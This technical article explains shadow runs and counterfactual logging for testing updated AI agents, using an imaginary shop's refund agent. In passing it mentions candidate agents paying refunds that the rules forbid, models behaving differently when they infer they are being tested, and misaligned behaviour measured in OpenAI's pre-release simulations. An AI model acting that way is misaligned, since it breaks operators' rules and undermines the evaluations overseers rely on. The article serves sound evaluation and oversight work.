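# Logging what a new AI agent would have done beside what the old one did, for safer updates

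## What it means to run a new agent beside the old one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can look up and change records, send messages or move money as well as write replies. Companies often update their agents by switching to a better model, rewriting the instructions or adding a function to a tool. Each time, they have to decide whether the new version should replace the one already serving users. To help them decide, they can give both versions the same requests, let only the old one act, and record what the old one did and what the new one would have done. Engineers call this a shadow run. The record is called a counterfactual log because it includes actions that were never taken.

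Operators run the new agent beside the old one because tests written in advance miss failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they don't match real usage. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a common case in which a fix looks strong on a curated test set and then does worse on the long tail of real documents. In the experiments of *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), even harmless-looking additions to a prompt had opposite effects on different skills, such as following instructions and producing strictly formatted output.

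*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives three reasons why pre-release tests are weak. The test suite may be too narrow to cover what people do with the model. Its prompts are often deliberately unrepresentative, because their writers picked them to provoke failures. And models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) points out that a new version of an agent can pass a benchmark and still fail under production load, interact unexpectedly with its tools, or cause effects in the outside world that can't be undone by restoring the earlier version.

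The alternative is to try the update on real users and watch the results, which exposes those users to whatever goes wrong. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a paper on customer-support agents at the bank Nubank, gives this as the reason for screening new versions first, since such failures can erode customers' trust.

### The refund agent

An imaginary online shop has a support agent that handles 100,000 conversations a week. The agent can look up an order, read the shop's refund rules, pay a refund, or pass the customer to a person. The shop wants to move it to a newer model with shorter instructions. The new version is better at nearly everything, but in one conversation in a thousand it pays a refund that the rules forbid. A suite of 200 test conversations would probably contain no such case. In service, the mistake would happen about 100 times a week,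 and the shop would struggle to get the money back.

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has seen. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions by their consequences. An AI agent's policy includes much more than the model. Lonkar describes an agent's configuration as six components: model, prompt, memory, tools, the logic that connects the steps, and the constraints on what the agent may do. Changing any of these creates a new policy, even if the shop keeps the same model and only reorders two sentences in the refund instructions.

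The *old agent* is the version now serving users (the literature calls it the legacy or incumbent policy). The *candidate* is the updated version the operator is considering for release. A *trajectory* is the sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results on one task.

Anthropic distinguishes an agent's trajectory from the *outcome*, which is the state of the world at the end. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Likewise, the shop's agent can write "I have refunded you" when no payment has gone out. This mismatch is normal in a shadow run, because the candidate can produce the message, and even the request to pay, without changing the shop's ledger.

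### The counterfactual question

Comparing two versions of an agent means asking what the other version would have done in the same situation, and what would have followed. The best-known statement of this question for a working computer system is in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of the system that places advertisements on the search engine Bing. The researchers wanted to know how the system would have performed if a different scoring model had been in place while it was collecting its data.

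Their notation makes it easy to see what a shadow run can supply. Let x be what the agent has seen, a its action and y the result. In the simplest case,

a = π(x, ε)

y = r(x, a, ε′)

where π is the policy, r is the response of the world, and ε and ε′ are independent sources of randomness. The operator owns π and can run it on any x at any time. Nobody owns r, since it has the customer in it. (In the advertising system, Bottou and colleagues remark, the functions describing the user are unknown because whoever designed the user left insufficient documentation.)

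If a candidate π\* replaces π, the counterfactual question has two parts: the action a\* = π\*(x, ε) and the result y\* = r(x, a\*, ε′). A shadow run computes only a\*. It can't produce y\* because the candidate's action never takes effect.

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked. The old agent asks for a photograph, while the candidate, in the shadow run, calls for an immediate full refund. The log records both choices, and a reviewer can check the candidate's against the shop's rules. But the log can't show whether the customer would have been satisfied with the refund or made a second claim the next week, because the customer's next message will respond to the old agent's request for a photograph. According to tianpan.co's *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing* (2026), a shadow run yields the candidate's first reply to real inputs but nothing about what would have happened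 next.

When the two versions choose the same action at a step, the recorded result is a fair sample of what the candidate's action would have led to. The candidate's result is missing only when they differ, and those are the cases the operator ran the comparison to find. In a task with many steps, each state depends on earlier states and actions, so one early difference can put everything after it in doubt. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the missing results from records of other cases, but only under conditions that agents often fail to meet.

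### Where the practice comes from

Software engineers were duplicating work without users seeing it well before anyone ran AI agents. Facebook (2008) prepared its chat service for some seventy million users with what it called a "dark launch". Ordinary Facebook pages connected to the new chat servers, looked up which friends were online and simulated sending messages, without showing any of this on screen. Gottschling, in *Best practices for monitoring dark launches*, describes a form of dark launch in which the operator sends a copy of live traffic to the new version of a service, returns none of its responses to users, and compares errors and speed between versions. Schenck (2022), in *Coming to terms*, likewise requires that only the existing version's output be used.

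This tradition supplies most of the infrastructure for shadow runs of agents but little guidance on how to judge the results. Facebook wanted to know whether its servers could handle the load. Two versions of a payment service should usually return the same answer, so a mismatch is probably a bug. But two versions of a support agent will word nearly every reply differently, and some of those differences are the improvements the operator wanted.

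Comparing *decisions* came with driver assistance. In 2016 the carmaker Tesla wanted its cars to rely more on radar, but the concave bottom of a soda can may look like a large and dangerous object on radar, Fortune (2016) reported. Braking for every such echo would be dangerous, so Tesla had its cars take no action on these signals at first. According to the company statement in ITPro's *How Tesla's Autopilot radar will now learn from human drivers*, the car's computer would silently compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, and send the comparison to Tesla. If several cars drove safely past the same object, Tesla's system would add that object to a list of harmless ones.

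*An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla as the first company to explicitly propose this "shadow mode" for mass-produced cars, to select useful data. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) describes a similar scheme that researchers developed for safety testing. A person drives while the automated system receives real sensor inputs but cannot control the steering or brakes. Differences between the system's virtual behaviour and the driver's actions point to critical situations.

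In the radar case, the real outcome shows whether the action not taken would have been a mistake. If the driver passes the object unharmed, braking was unnecessary. Refund decisions can rarely be checked this way. When the old agent refuses a refund and the customer stops replying, the shop learns very little about what would have happened if it had paid.

This use of the word "counterfactual" comes from web experiments and advertising. In *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, Deng and Hu (2015) dealt with search features that affect only a small share of traffic, in some cases under 0.1%. A spelling suggestion, for example, matters only to people who misspell something. Comparing everyone who has such a feature with everyone who lacks it makes the effect hard to detect, because the feature never affects most of them. Deng and Hu therefore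 narrowed the analysis to cases where the feature fired or would have fired. For users without the feature, the system has to record each time it *would* have appeared, which they called counterfactual logging.

### Two practices with one name

Engineers now use "counterfactual logging" for two different things, and the confusion has practical consequences.

Spotify's *What is Counterfactual Logging?* defines counterfactual logging as recording what another version of a system would have shown, alongside what the system did show. A music service might store the songs the listener saw along with the songs a new recommender would have picked. The service runs the other version at the time and records its choice. Deng and Hu use the term this way too, and a shadow run also fits the definition.

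tianpan.co's *Counterfactual Logging* gives the name to something else: storing enough about each request today that an operator can put the same request to a different model later. No second version runs when the customer writes in, and it may not even exist yet. What matters is everything the model saw, such as the exact prompt and the full results of its tool calls. The old model's own reply, useful as it is for comparison, isn't part of what a later run needs.

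A shop that has only the first kind of record can compare the old agent with the one candidate that ran beside it. When a different model comes out the following month, those stored choices are of no help in judging it, unless the shop also kept the inputs. A shop with only the second kind can try as many later models as it likes, but until it does so it knows nothing about how any of them would behave. It is clearer to keep the name counterfactual log for a record of what a version not in charge would have done, and to call the stored inputs a replayable log. Running a candidate on them is a *replay*. (A replay then produces a counterfactual log of its own, only later.)

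### The usual order of release

After ordinary testing, operators generally move a new agent through stages in which a bad one could hurt more and more people, from nobody at first to everybody at the end. The table lists these stages in their common order. Many teams skip a stage, and canary releases and A/B tests often overlap.

| Stage | What happens | Users exposed to the candidate | What the operator can measure |
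|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The candidate answers stored requests | None | Its choices on past requests |
| Shadow run | The candidate answers live requests, but only the old agent's actions take effect | None | Its choices on current requests, plus speed and errors under real load |
| Canary release | The candidate serves a small share of real users | That share | Real outcomes, mainly large or obvious failures |
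| A/B test | Chance assigns each user to one version | Everyone in the candidate's group | The average difference in real outcomes |
| Full release | The candidate serves everyone | All | Real outcomes, with no comparison group left |

Replay comes first because it is flexible. The shop can run five candidates overnight on the same month of requests, discard four, and repeat. Williams and colleagues use a restricted form of replay on ChatGPT conversations. They keep a past conversation up to some user message and have the candidate write only the next response. They call this a single-turn approximation, since it may miss how the user and the new model would have adapted to each other. A shadow run then uses this week's customer requests and order records, and shows whether the candidate can keep up with the traffic.

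The dividing line in the table falls between the shadow run and the canary. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls shadow mode passive because the new policy only proposes actions while the existing controller acts, and calls A/B testing active because some traffic goes through the new policy and produces real results. For safety-critical networks, Bista advises passing the shadow stage before starting A/B tests.

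A canary release limits the damage while those first real results come in. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic at first and watching for 24 to 48 hours. At 5%, the shop's candidate would handle 5,000 conversations a week and pay about five forbidden refunds, compared with about a hundred in a full release. But the smaller sample makes the problem easier to miss, with only about five bad refunds among 5,000 conversations.

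An A/B test measures the difference in results between two versions of an agent. No customer can have the same conversation with both, so the operator never sees both results for one person. Deng and Hu explain that the average of the individual differences equals the difference between the two averages, so the operator can estimate each average from a separate group, provided that customers are assigned to the groups purely at random. An A/B test therefore gives results for both versions, but from different customers, whereas a shadow run gives both versions' choices for the same customer but only one result.

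Nubank's experience shows why the live stage is hard to skip, and why teams would not want to do all their testing there. Before going live, Alcobaça and colleagues had candidate agents talk to simulated customers and receive simulated tool results. They screened 29 configurations built on openly available models this way, in over 16,000 conversations, without involving real customers. In a live A/B test, the model they chose raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for human support by 8.82 percentage points, with no statistically significant change in customer satisfaction. A shadow run could not have measured either outcome, because whether customers give up and ask for a person depends on how the agent treated them, and the satisfaction score comes from a survey about the conversation they actually had.

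Live tests are slow, though. Bottou and colleagues estimated that a typical advertising experiment takes a couple of months, and Anthropic says tests of agents take days or weeks. Live tests also use up traffic, which is a reason to run them only on candidates that have passed the earlier stages.

At full release the shop loses its comparison group. It can reinstate the old agent within minutes if something goes wrong, but as Lonkar notes, a rollback restores the configuration and does not undo irreversible actions, so it would not reverse any refunds the candidate has already paid.

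## Running the new agent without letting it act

A shadow run is easy to arrange for an agent that only writes text, since the operator can record the text without sending it to anyone. It is harder for an agent that calls tools, because the agent's next step depends on what each tool returns, and the operator has to decide what to send back.

### One request, step by step

When the customer whose lamp arrived cracked writes to the shop, her message reaches the gateway, the program that receives messages and passes them to an agent. The gateway adds details from the shop's records, such as her customer number and the order she is writing about, and sends the message to the old agent. It also puts a copy in a separate queue for the candidate. It should make this copy after adding the details. Otherwise the candidate would have to ask for the order number, and the log would show the agents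 behaving differently only because their inputs differed.

Both agents need to see the same conversation, customer history, and order record as they stood when the customer wrote. Their prompts can differ, because the candidate's shorter instructions are part of the policy the shop is testing. The order record can change between the two runs. If the candidate starts ten minutes late, the record may already contain a note that the old agent has asked for a photograph, and the candidate will read that decision before making its own. The gateway can prevent this by saving a snapshot of the records with the message.

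The old agent works as usual. It looks up the order, reads the refund rules and writes a reply asking for a photograph, which the gateway sends at once. None of these steps waits for the candidate, so the customer never notices if the candidate crashes.

Meanwhile the candidate looks up the same order and calls the refund tool for the full price of $40. The call never reaches the payment system because all of the candidate's tools lead to an interceptor, a program that records the name and arguments of each call and controls what each call returns. In the simplest design, the interceptor ends the run after recording the refund call. The gateway then stores both agents' records under one identifier, so a reviewer can compare the old agent's request for a photograph with the candidate's attempted refund.

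When the customer sends her photograph, the shop can let the candidate continue along its own branch, or return it to the conversation as it really happened and ask for its next step from there. Williams and colleagues do the second in their single-turn replays, which gives a fresh comparison on real input at every turn. But the candidate then only appears in conversations shaped by the old agent's replies, so the log may never show faults that do damage only after several of the candidate's own turns.

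### Keeping the candidate's output away from the real action

In a shadow run, the candidate's output must not reach anything that affects the real action, a condition usually called non-interference. Customers need this for their safety, and the shop needs it because otherwise the old agent's results would no longer be a fair record of its own behavior.

Wang (2026), in *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*, writes the condition as a formula. Wang, who works at Tencent, was testing a controller that decides how much of a conversation an agent keeps in view, how detailed its prompt should be and how much it may use its tools. Before the controller decided anything for real, Wang ran it passively beside the existing rules. With h for the history and x for what the controller sees, the condition is

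P(a_real | h, x, do(a_shadow = a)) = P(a_real | h, x) for every a

The *do* is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable by hand rather than observing its value. So the formula means that replacing the candidate's output with anything at all would not change the probability of each real action.

Wang calls this "a software-architecture guarantee, not a statistical independence claim". Two refund agents will still often agree because they read the same complaint, so the shop can't tell from the level of agreement in the log whether there is a leak. To find one, the shop has to intervene, as the formula describes. It can switch the shadow run off for a random half of its conversations and see whether the old agent pays different refunds or makes more errors in the other half. This won't catch leaks that affect both halves, such as overloaded servers, so the shop should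 also switch the shadow run on and off by the hour for all conversations.

Wang concludes only that the controller's recommendations stayed within their limits and that the recommending and logging could run without *intentionally* affecting the real agent. Accidental effects are the bigger worry. Wang's controller was easy to isolate because it produces three numbers, which the runtime only has to ignore. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at Uber that is similarly easy to isolate, because it watches production traffic in shadow mode without enforcing its decisions to allow or block. A full agent is harder to isolate because it has an output for every tool it can call, writes to memory and uses up shared resources.

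The candidate can affect customers most directly through shared memory. Suppose both versions of the agent read and write the same notes on each customer. The interceptor reports to the candidate that its refund went through, and the candidate writes "refunded in full" in the notes. When the customer writes again, the old agent reads the note and wrongly tells her the money is on its way. To prevent this, the shop can give the candidate its own copy of the notes and keep its changes out of the original.

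Caches are easier to overlook. A cache stores recent answers so that a system doesn't have to work them out again. If the candidate looks up an order a few seconds before the old agent does, the old agent may get the stored answer and miss a delivery update that arrived in between. Some support systems also cache whole replies and reuse them for similar questions. If the candidate's replies are stored there too, a customer will eventually receive one.

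The candidate can also change what the old agent does by using up capacity they share, even if no information passes between them. Suppose the courier's tracking service accepts at most 100 lookups a minute from the shop. With both agents making lookups, the shop reaches that limit sooner. On a busy evening, the service starts refusing the old agent's lookups, and the old agent tells customers it can't find their parcels. Extra load on the shop's own servers can do similar harm by causing slow replies and timeouts.

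*Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) treats this kind of contention as something to test before production, including whether agent traffic and interactive users get fair shares of capacity. It also notes that hardware needs depend on whole sessions, in which prompts grow turn by turn and one agent may start several others. A candidate that takes more steps than the old agent can therefore more than double the load. The shop can give the candidate separate quotas and drop its copies of requests first when traffic peaks. The log will then be least complete for the busiest hours, when parcels are late and customers are angriest, so the shop should at least record which requests it dropped.

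An interceptor can let a write through by mistake. It often works from a list of which tools only read data and which change something, and the list can be wrong. A tool named "get return label" may create a new label, and charge for it, every time an agent calls it. "Verify customer" may text a code to the customer's phone. A general tool for database queries can read or write depending on the query. It is safer to give the candidate read-only credentials, so that the payment system rejects a write even if the interceptor lets it through. The interceptor should also block any tool that nobody has classified.

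People can also break the condition. If a support worker pays a refund because a dashboard shows that the candidate would have paid it, the candidate has in effect acted.

### What to send back when the candidate calls a tool

Operators have five main ways to handle the candidate's tool calls, and most systems mix them. The table shows how each would treat the $40 refund in the lamp case and a lookup of the lamp's warranty, which the old agent never checked.

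| Method | The candidate calls for the refund | The candidate looks up the warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Block writes | The interceptor returns an error or a made-up success, or ends the run | Reads need one of the other methods |
| Return recorded results | No record fits, unless the old agent made the same payment | No record fits |
| Read-only access | The payment system refuses | The candidate sees the real record as it stands now |
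| Copied environment | The candidate changes a copy of the ledger | The candidate sees the record as it stood when the shop made the copy |
| Tool simulator | A model writes a confirmation | A model writes a warranty record, which may be wrong |

The interceptor must at least block writes, but what it returns to the candidate affects everything afterwards. An error may make the candidate retry, apologise or hand the customer to a person, none of which it would have done if the payment had gone through. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour, so returning an error for every write could make a candidate look worse than it is. If the interceptor instead returns a made-up success, the candidate may check the ledger, find no payment and pay again, and the log will then show a double refund that the interceptor caused.

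Ending the run at the first write avoids both problems, but it doesn't show what the candidate would have done next. This is often a good tradeoff for the shop, because its main worry is a refund the rules forbid, and the attempted call already includes the amount and order number needed to spot one. But an agent that changes a dozen files before finishing a task would have most of its run cut off.

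Returning recorded results works well as long as the candidate makes the same calls as the old agent. If both look up the same order with the same arguments, the interceptor can return the stored result, which is free and certainly realistic. But that result is correct only if the order hasn't changed between the two calls. If the old agent looked up the order again after adding a note to it, the interceptor has to determine which of the two results fits the candidate's call.

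### The divergence point

Sooner or later the candidate chooses a different action from the old agent's, and the first step where this happens is the *divergence point*. After that step, the recorded observations follow from the old agent's actions, so they no longer match the situation the candidate would be in.

Suppose the candidate asks the customer whether she would prefer a refund or a replacement, instead of calling for a refund straight away. The old agent asked her for a photograph, so her next recorded message is a picture of the cracked lamp, which doesn't answer the candidate's question. If the shop feeds the candidate that picture as her reply, the candidate may ask again or guess. A reviewer would then see an agent that repeats itself or pays out without waiting for an answer, although the way the shop ran the test caused the problem.

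The shop could have a language model play the customer, as the Nubank researchers did in their screening. The simulated customer would answer the question, but money goes out only if she answers "refund" rather than "replacement". The refund rate after that point therefore depends on how the model simulates customers as well as on what the candidate does. To learn how much the candidate would really pay out, the shop has to separate the refunds attempted at or before the divergence point from those that depend on an invented answer.

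Two agents are more likely to diverge on long tasks than on short ones. If they act alike with probability 0.95 at each step, independently of earlier steps, the chance that they match for all n steps is 0.95ⁿ. That is 74% for six steps, which might be the length of a support conversation, and 36% for twenty. Williams and colleagues say that a typical trajectory of a coding agent can involve hundreds of tool calls. Even at 99% agreement per step, only about 13% of pairs would reach 200 steps without diverging.

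Agents often don't recover from an early difference either. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined cases in which a tool ran with one wrong argument in a valid format, which a format check cannot catch. Two thirds of the tasks the agent would otherwise have solved ended wrong, and agents rarely repeated the call with the right value. This suggests that an operator cannot count on the two trajectories converging again after a difference in a tool call, although the candidate's different step may be the better one.

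Two agents will rarely write the same sentence, so if every change in wording counted as a divergence, almost every run would end at the first reply. A more useful rule counts a divergence only when the new agent calls a different tool, changes an argument that matters, or sends a message that calls for a different answer. If the old agent wrote "Please send a photo" and the new one writes "Could you share a picture of the damage?", the recorded reply still fits and the run can continue. If the new agent asks about replacements instead, the recorded reply no longer answers it.

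### Going past it with live reads and copies

To follow the candidate beyond the divergence point, the operator needs an environment that can respond to actions the old agent never took. Read-only access to the real systems partly meets this need. For example, the candidate can look up the lamp's warranty and get a correct answer.

The candidate may read true information at the wrong moment, however. Suppose the old agent pays a refund and the candidate reads the ledger a second later. The candidate sees that the customer already has her money and declines to pay. The log then shows the candidate declining a refund that it might have paid if it had read the ledger earlier. Non-interference doesn't prevent this, because it only forbids the candidate from influencing the real action, and here the real action influences the candidate. The error grows with delay, so it would be much worse in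 a replay of last month's requests against today's records than in a shadow run.

In a copied environment, the candidate can write data as well as read it. The shop restores copies of its order database and ledger to their state when the customer's message arrived. The candidate issues refunds in the copied ledger and can see them there if it checks later, but no money is ever paid out.

Operators can test whether a copy is faithful. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which builds tests for coding agents from recorded sessions, replays the original tool calls in order in the restored copy and compares each result with the recorded one. A language model scores each match, giving 1 for identical results and lower scores for larger differences. If every call scores 1, the copy reproduces the whole recorded trajectory. This is a sensible minimum, but it covers only the calls the old agent made. The candidate's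 warranty lookup might need a table that nobody restored, and the replay would not detect that.

For programs whose output depends only on their inputs, copying can work almost perfectly. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that run a simulation program, researchers rebuilt the input files, reran the same program with the same database, and compared 5,009 of the new reports with the stored ones. Of these, 4,971 were identical, and the other 38 differed only in the order of their lines. The shop's refund rules and order lookups are much like this program. But the shop cannot copy the courier's tracking service or the payment provider, because they belong to other companies.

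### Simulated tools

A *tool simulator* fills such gaps by producing the answer a tool would probably have given. It can be an ordinary program or a language model. It can respond to calls that no record contains, but its responses may be wrong.

Simulators make few mistakes on well-specified tools. *SynthTools* (2025) compared a language-model simulator with 20 tools whose behaviour was fixed in code, and the simulator matched them in 151 of 161 calls. Most of the mismatches came from the order of checks, such as whether a tool checks the password before or after the other inputs. The order matters because an agent that gets "wrong password" will do something different from one that gets "missing order number".

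Simulated tools tend to reproduce error messages poorly. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated and real versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark on 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. The researchers worked out the system's state just before each real call and loaded it into the simulator, so that any mismatch would come from the simulator's logic rather than a different starting point. A baseline built from the documentation alone returned generic errors where the real server gives specific codes, while the tools the researchers built from observed behaviour reproduced those codes.

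*Gecko* (2026) measured how much these imperfections affect the final verdict. A language model judged whether an agent had completed its task, once from runs with real tools and once from runs with simulated ones. It recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases. In this test, simulation made the judge reject more successful runs without making it miss more failures. An operator could tolerate that kind of error, but one benchmark is weak evidence that the result would hold for refunds.

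### OpenAI's test on coding agents

Williams and colleagues ran the largest test of tool simulation so far, on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They had a language model answer the agent's tool calls, because rebuilding everything outside the conversation can be practically impossible. Giving an unreleased model live tools could also cause the harms they wanted to predict, such as leaked information or damaging changes.

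They used roughly 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI's own employees, sampled uniformly from traffic for which they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had produced the originals. GPT-5.5 played the candidate and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator received four aids:

- The original trajectory. If the candidate made the same call as the old model, the simulator could return the same result, and for a similar call it could adapt the old one. This also let it reproduce failures from the original run, such as a service that was briefly down.
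- The codebase as it stood at the time, in a container (a sealed-off computing environment), including files that the programmer hadn't yet put under version control. The simulator could run commands there and return what they really produced, unless they needed the network or other outside state.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, to show what a given tool's answers usually look like.
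- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator could find out what a network call would probably have returned.

The four aids are the table's methods under different names: recorded results, a copied environment and live reads, with a language model to fill in what they don't cover. This seems a better design than using a model to simulate everything, and the results support it.

To measure realism, the researchers gave another model, the discriminator, a shared opening and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. They had tuned the simulator and discriminator against each other over eight rounds, improving the simulator's prompt and then the discriminator's. Without the aids, the discriminator mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time, so it was clearly good at spotting unaided simulations. With all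 four aids, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the researchers tested appeared to help on its own, and the gains seemed to add up.

Still, the test measures whether a simulated run looks real to a particular model, and a realistic answer can be false. Suppose the candidate checks whether the lamp customer has made earlier claims. A simulator could return "no earlier claims" or "two earlier claims", and no discriminator would flag either answer because both are equally believable. Yet the refund may be allowed in one case and forbidden in the other. For a coding agent, "all tests passed" is just as plausible as a failure. Checking for truth requires comparing the simulated answer with the real one, as *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) does when it grades simulated tool responses for factual accuracy, consistency with earlier state and completeness.

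GPT-5.4 wrote the tool responses, and the discriminator was also based on it, so the two may share blind spots. *EnvSimBench* (2026) describes a related difficulty, the circular validation problem, which arises when model-generated labels are treated as ground truth. It instead checks each simulated step against an answer computed by a program.

The 49.5% is also an average, so it may hide poor results on the runs the shop would care about most. Williams and colleagues say that the original trajectory helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path. Those are the runs past the divergence point. A simulator could do very well on runs that stay close to the record and poorly on the rest, and a single win rate wouldn't show the difference.

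A second check is closer to what an operator needs because it tests behaviour as well as appearance. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own account of the work, reports that rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own traffic with simulated tools gave rates of misaligned behaviour that matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". But the records fit GPT-5.4's habits best. GPT-5.5 came out as more misaligned in most categories, and the same-model check can't rule out that part of this increase arose because the simulator worked less well for GPT-5.5.

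OpenAI simulated tools but not people, which leaves a further gap for the refund agent. Each run covered a single assistant turn, regardless of how many tool calls it contained. Code is also unusually easy to put in a container. A shop could give a simulator its order database and a month of past payment responses, but those files wouldn't show how the lamp customer would answer a question about replacements.

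### Does the shadow stage find anything new?

The machinery for shadow runs is worth building only if the runs catch faults that simpler isolated tests miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that could grasp, align and place objects. For each of these three skills, they prepared six harmless updates and eight faulty ones. Some faulty updates changed the format of their inputs or requested wider permissions. Others behaved more aggressively, retried too often, or removed the means of recovering from a failure.

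An update that passed the compatibility checks first ran alone in a sandbox on standard tasks with added noise, delays and broken tools. It then ran in shadow, receiving the same inputs as the active version, which alone controlled the task. The system recorded where the two versions' outputs, rule violations and execution traces differed.

The sandbox caught 60% of the problems detected, and the other 40% appeared only in shadow. The sandbox was good at finding updates that stalled or could no longer recover, but it missed every case of *retry instability*, in which a skill keeps repeating a failed action. Across five runs with different random seeds, the shadow stage found an average of eight cases of retry instability per run, and 17 cases in which the sandbox had missed drift towards breaking the rules. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to live timing and richer inputs.

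They also estimated that removing the shadow stage would raise the share of activated updates that led to unsafe behaviour from zero to 6.2%, while lowering the arm's success rate only from 67.7% to 67.2%. An operator who watched only the success rate would have seen no reason to keep the stage. The researchers calculated these figures mostly from recorded data instead of rerunning the whole shortened pipeline, though a partial rerun agreed to within two percentage points.

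The 40% figure shouldn't be applied to support agents. The researchers planted the faults themselves, in categories their checks were designed to find, so the proportions reflect their choice of faults. The figure also counts detections, and one bad update could produce several. All the tests, including the supposedly live task, ran in a physics simulator. It is unknown whether a real arm would have produced the same split, and the simulator is even less like work with a real customer, who reacts to what an agent writes.

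The mechanism is more likely to carry over than the number. Suppose the payment provider slows down every Friday evening, and the candidate, after waiting too long for a confirmation, sends the refund again. A sandbox with an instant payment stub would never trigger this fault. A shadow run could, but only if its interceptor let the run continue past the first refund call. The shop would have to answer that call from a copy or a simulator, and delay the answer by as long as the real provider was taking that evening. Qin and colleagues, whose robot had only one arm, ran the shadow version in a parallel simulator, where its actions had consequences and it could fail and try again.

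## What the log has to record

Many questions about a shadow run come up after it ends. Someone may ask in November why the old agent requested a photograph of a cracked lamp in October, or whether a model released since then would have requested one too. By then the shop can't recover most details it didn't record, so it has to decide in advance what each record will contain.

### What the model saw

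To explain a decision, the shop needs a record of the context, which is the complete text the model received before it acted. The customer's message is a small part of it. The agent's software adds instructions, notes from memory, passages from the refund rules and tool results, then cuts whatever doesn't fit. tianpan.co advises storing the finished text byte for byte, because a template and its saved values may no longer produce the same text after someone edits the template. The software may also condense a tool's result before passing it to the model, such as by reducing a 12-row table of orders to a four-line summary. A reviewer who has only the table may blame the model for ignoring a row that the summary left out.

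The shop should store the task, observations and past actions as well as the finished text, because a candidate may assemble its context differently. If the old agent reads the last ten messages of a conversation and the candidate reads all of them, the old agent's context won't contain everything the candidate needs. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares agents on shared records of past tasks. Each agent gets the same task, observations and past actions, and rebuilds its input using its own rules for what to keep, retrieve and summarise.

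The shop also has to save the context at the moment of the decision. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a Microsoft system that learned which articles to show on sites such as MSN. They had seen logs that stored a pointer to a database entry, which another process later changed. To measure the effect of such errors, they corrupted MSN's training records in several ways and compared each trained policy's estimated performance on those records with its estimate on clean test data. With correct records, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other. Resetting the browsing history in 20% of the records made them differ by a factor of 1.2. Including the chosen action among the inputs to the choice made them differ by a factor of 8.7. The shop would make this last mistake if it saved the customer's file as context after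 paying a refund, because the file would already mention the refund.

### Which version ran, and what it did

It is safer to store a hash of the prompt and of each tool's description than a version label such as "support agent 12", which is useful only if nobody changes the agent without changing the label. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. The record should also include the exact model name and all settings, including defaults the software applied silently. One such setting is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. With these fields, the shop can later tell whether a change in behaviour began with a new prompt, model or setting.

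The assignment field records which version acted, which ran in shadow, and how the system chose between them. In AWS's *Run an A/B test with configuration bundles*, a bundle is a numbered version of the agent's configuration, which can include the system prompt, model name and tool descriptions. The system assigns each session to a bundle in proportions the operator sets, such as 80 to 20, and keeps it there. The record should include the proportions in force at the time, because operators change them as a release proceeds.

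For each tool call, the log has to record the arguments, the full result, the time and the order. A log of final decisions alone can miss important differences between runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes three runs of an agent on a record with a negative trade price. All three ended in the decision to quarantine the record, but the agent called the tool for alerting a person in only one of them.

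The candidate's calls need the same fields, plus a label showing whether each result came from a real system, an old record, a copy or a simulator. Without that label, a reviewer could mistake a made-up warranty from a simulator for a fact about the lamp.

### Running an old request again

Suppose the shop stores only the customer's message and sends it to a new candidate a month later. By then, the order record already shows the refund, the price has changed from $40 to $32, and the refund rules have a new paragraph about glass. The refund tool may also require an argument that didn't exist in October. If the candidate decides differently from the old agent, the cause may be any of these changes rather than the new model.

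*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent at its boundaries, the points where it calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Each record contains the input, the output, and details such as the model version and sampling settings. The records are numbered to distinguish repeated calls, such as two order lookups. During a replay, the operator can return recorded outputs at some boundaries and run the others again. To test a new model, the shop would run the model and return the recorded tool results. To test a new spending limit inside the refund tool, it would return the model's recorded call and run the tool.

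Returning every tool output from the record would test nothing new. Chawla and Koul showed this with six recorded failures, including a refund whose amount came from the order number. They repaired the tools, then made 192 small changes to the repaired code, 82 of which affected behaviour on the recorded inputs. Tests that ran the tools live caught 51 of the 82, including every change that let the unsafe action through, while tests that returned every output from the record caught none. The incidents were short and used scripted stand-ins for the models, so the experiment shows that running tools live can catch faults that recorded outputs miss, but not how often it would do so in a real agent.

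A recorded boundary is reliable only if the recorded input fully determines its output. For example, a tool that checks whether an order can still be returned may take only the order number as input but also read today's date. If the shop runs that tool live during a replay in November, an order that passed the check in October may fail. The shop therefore has to record the date as an input and supply it during the replay.

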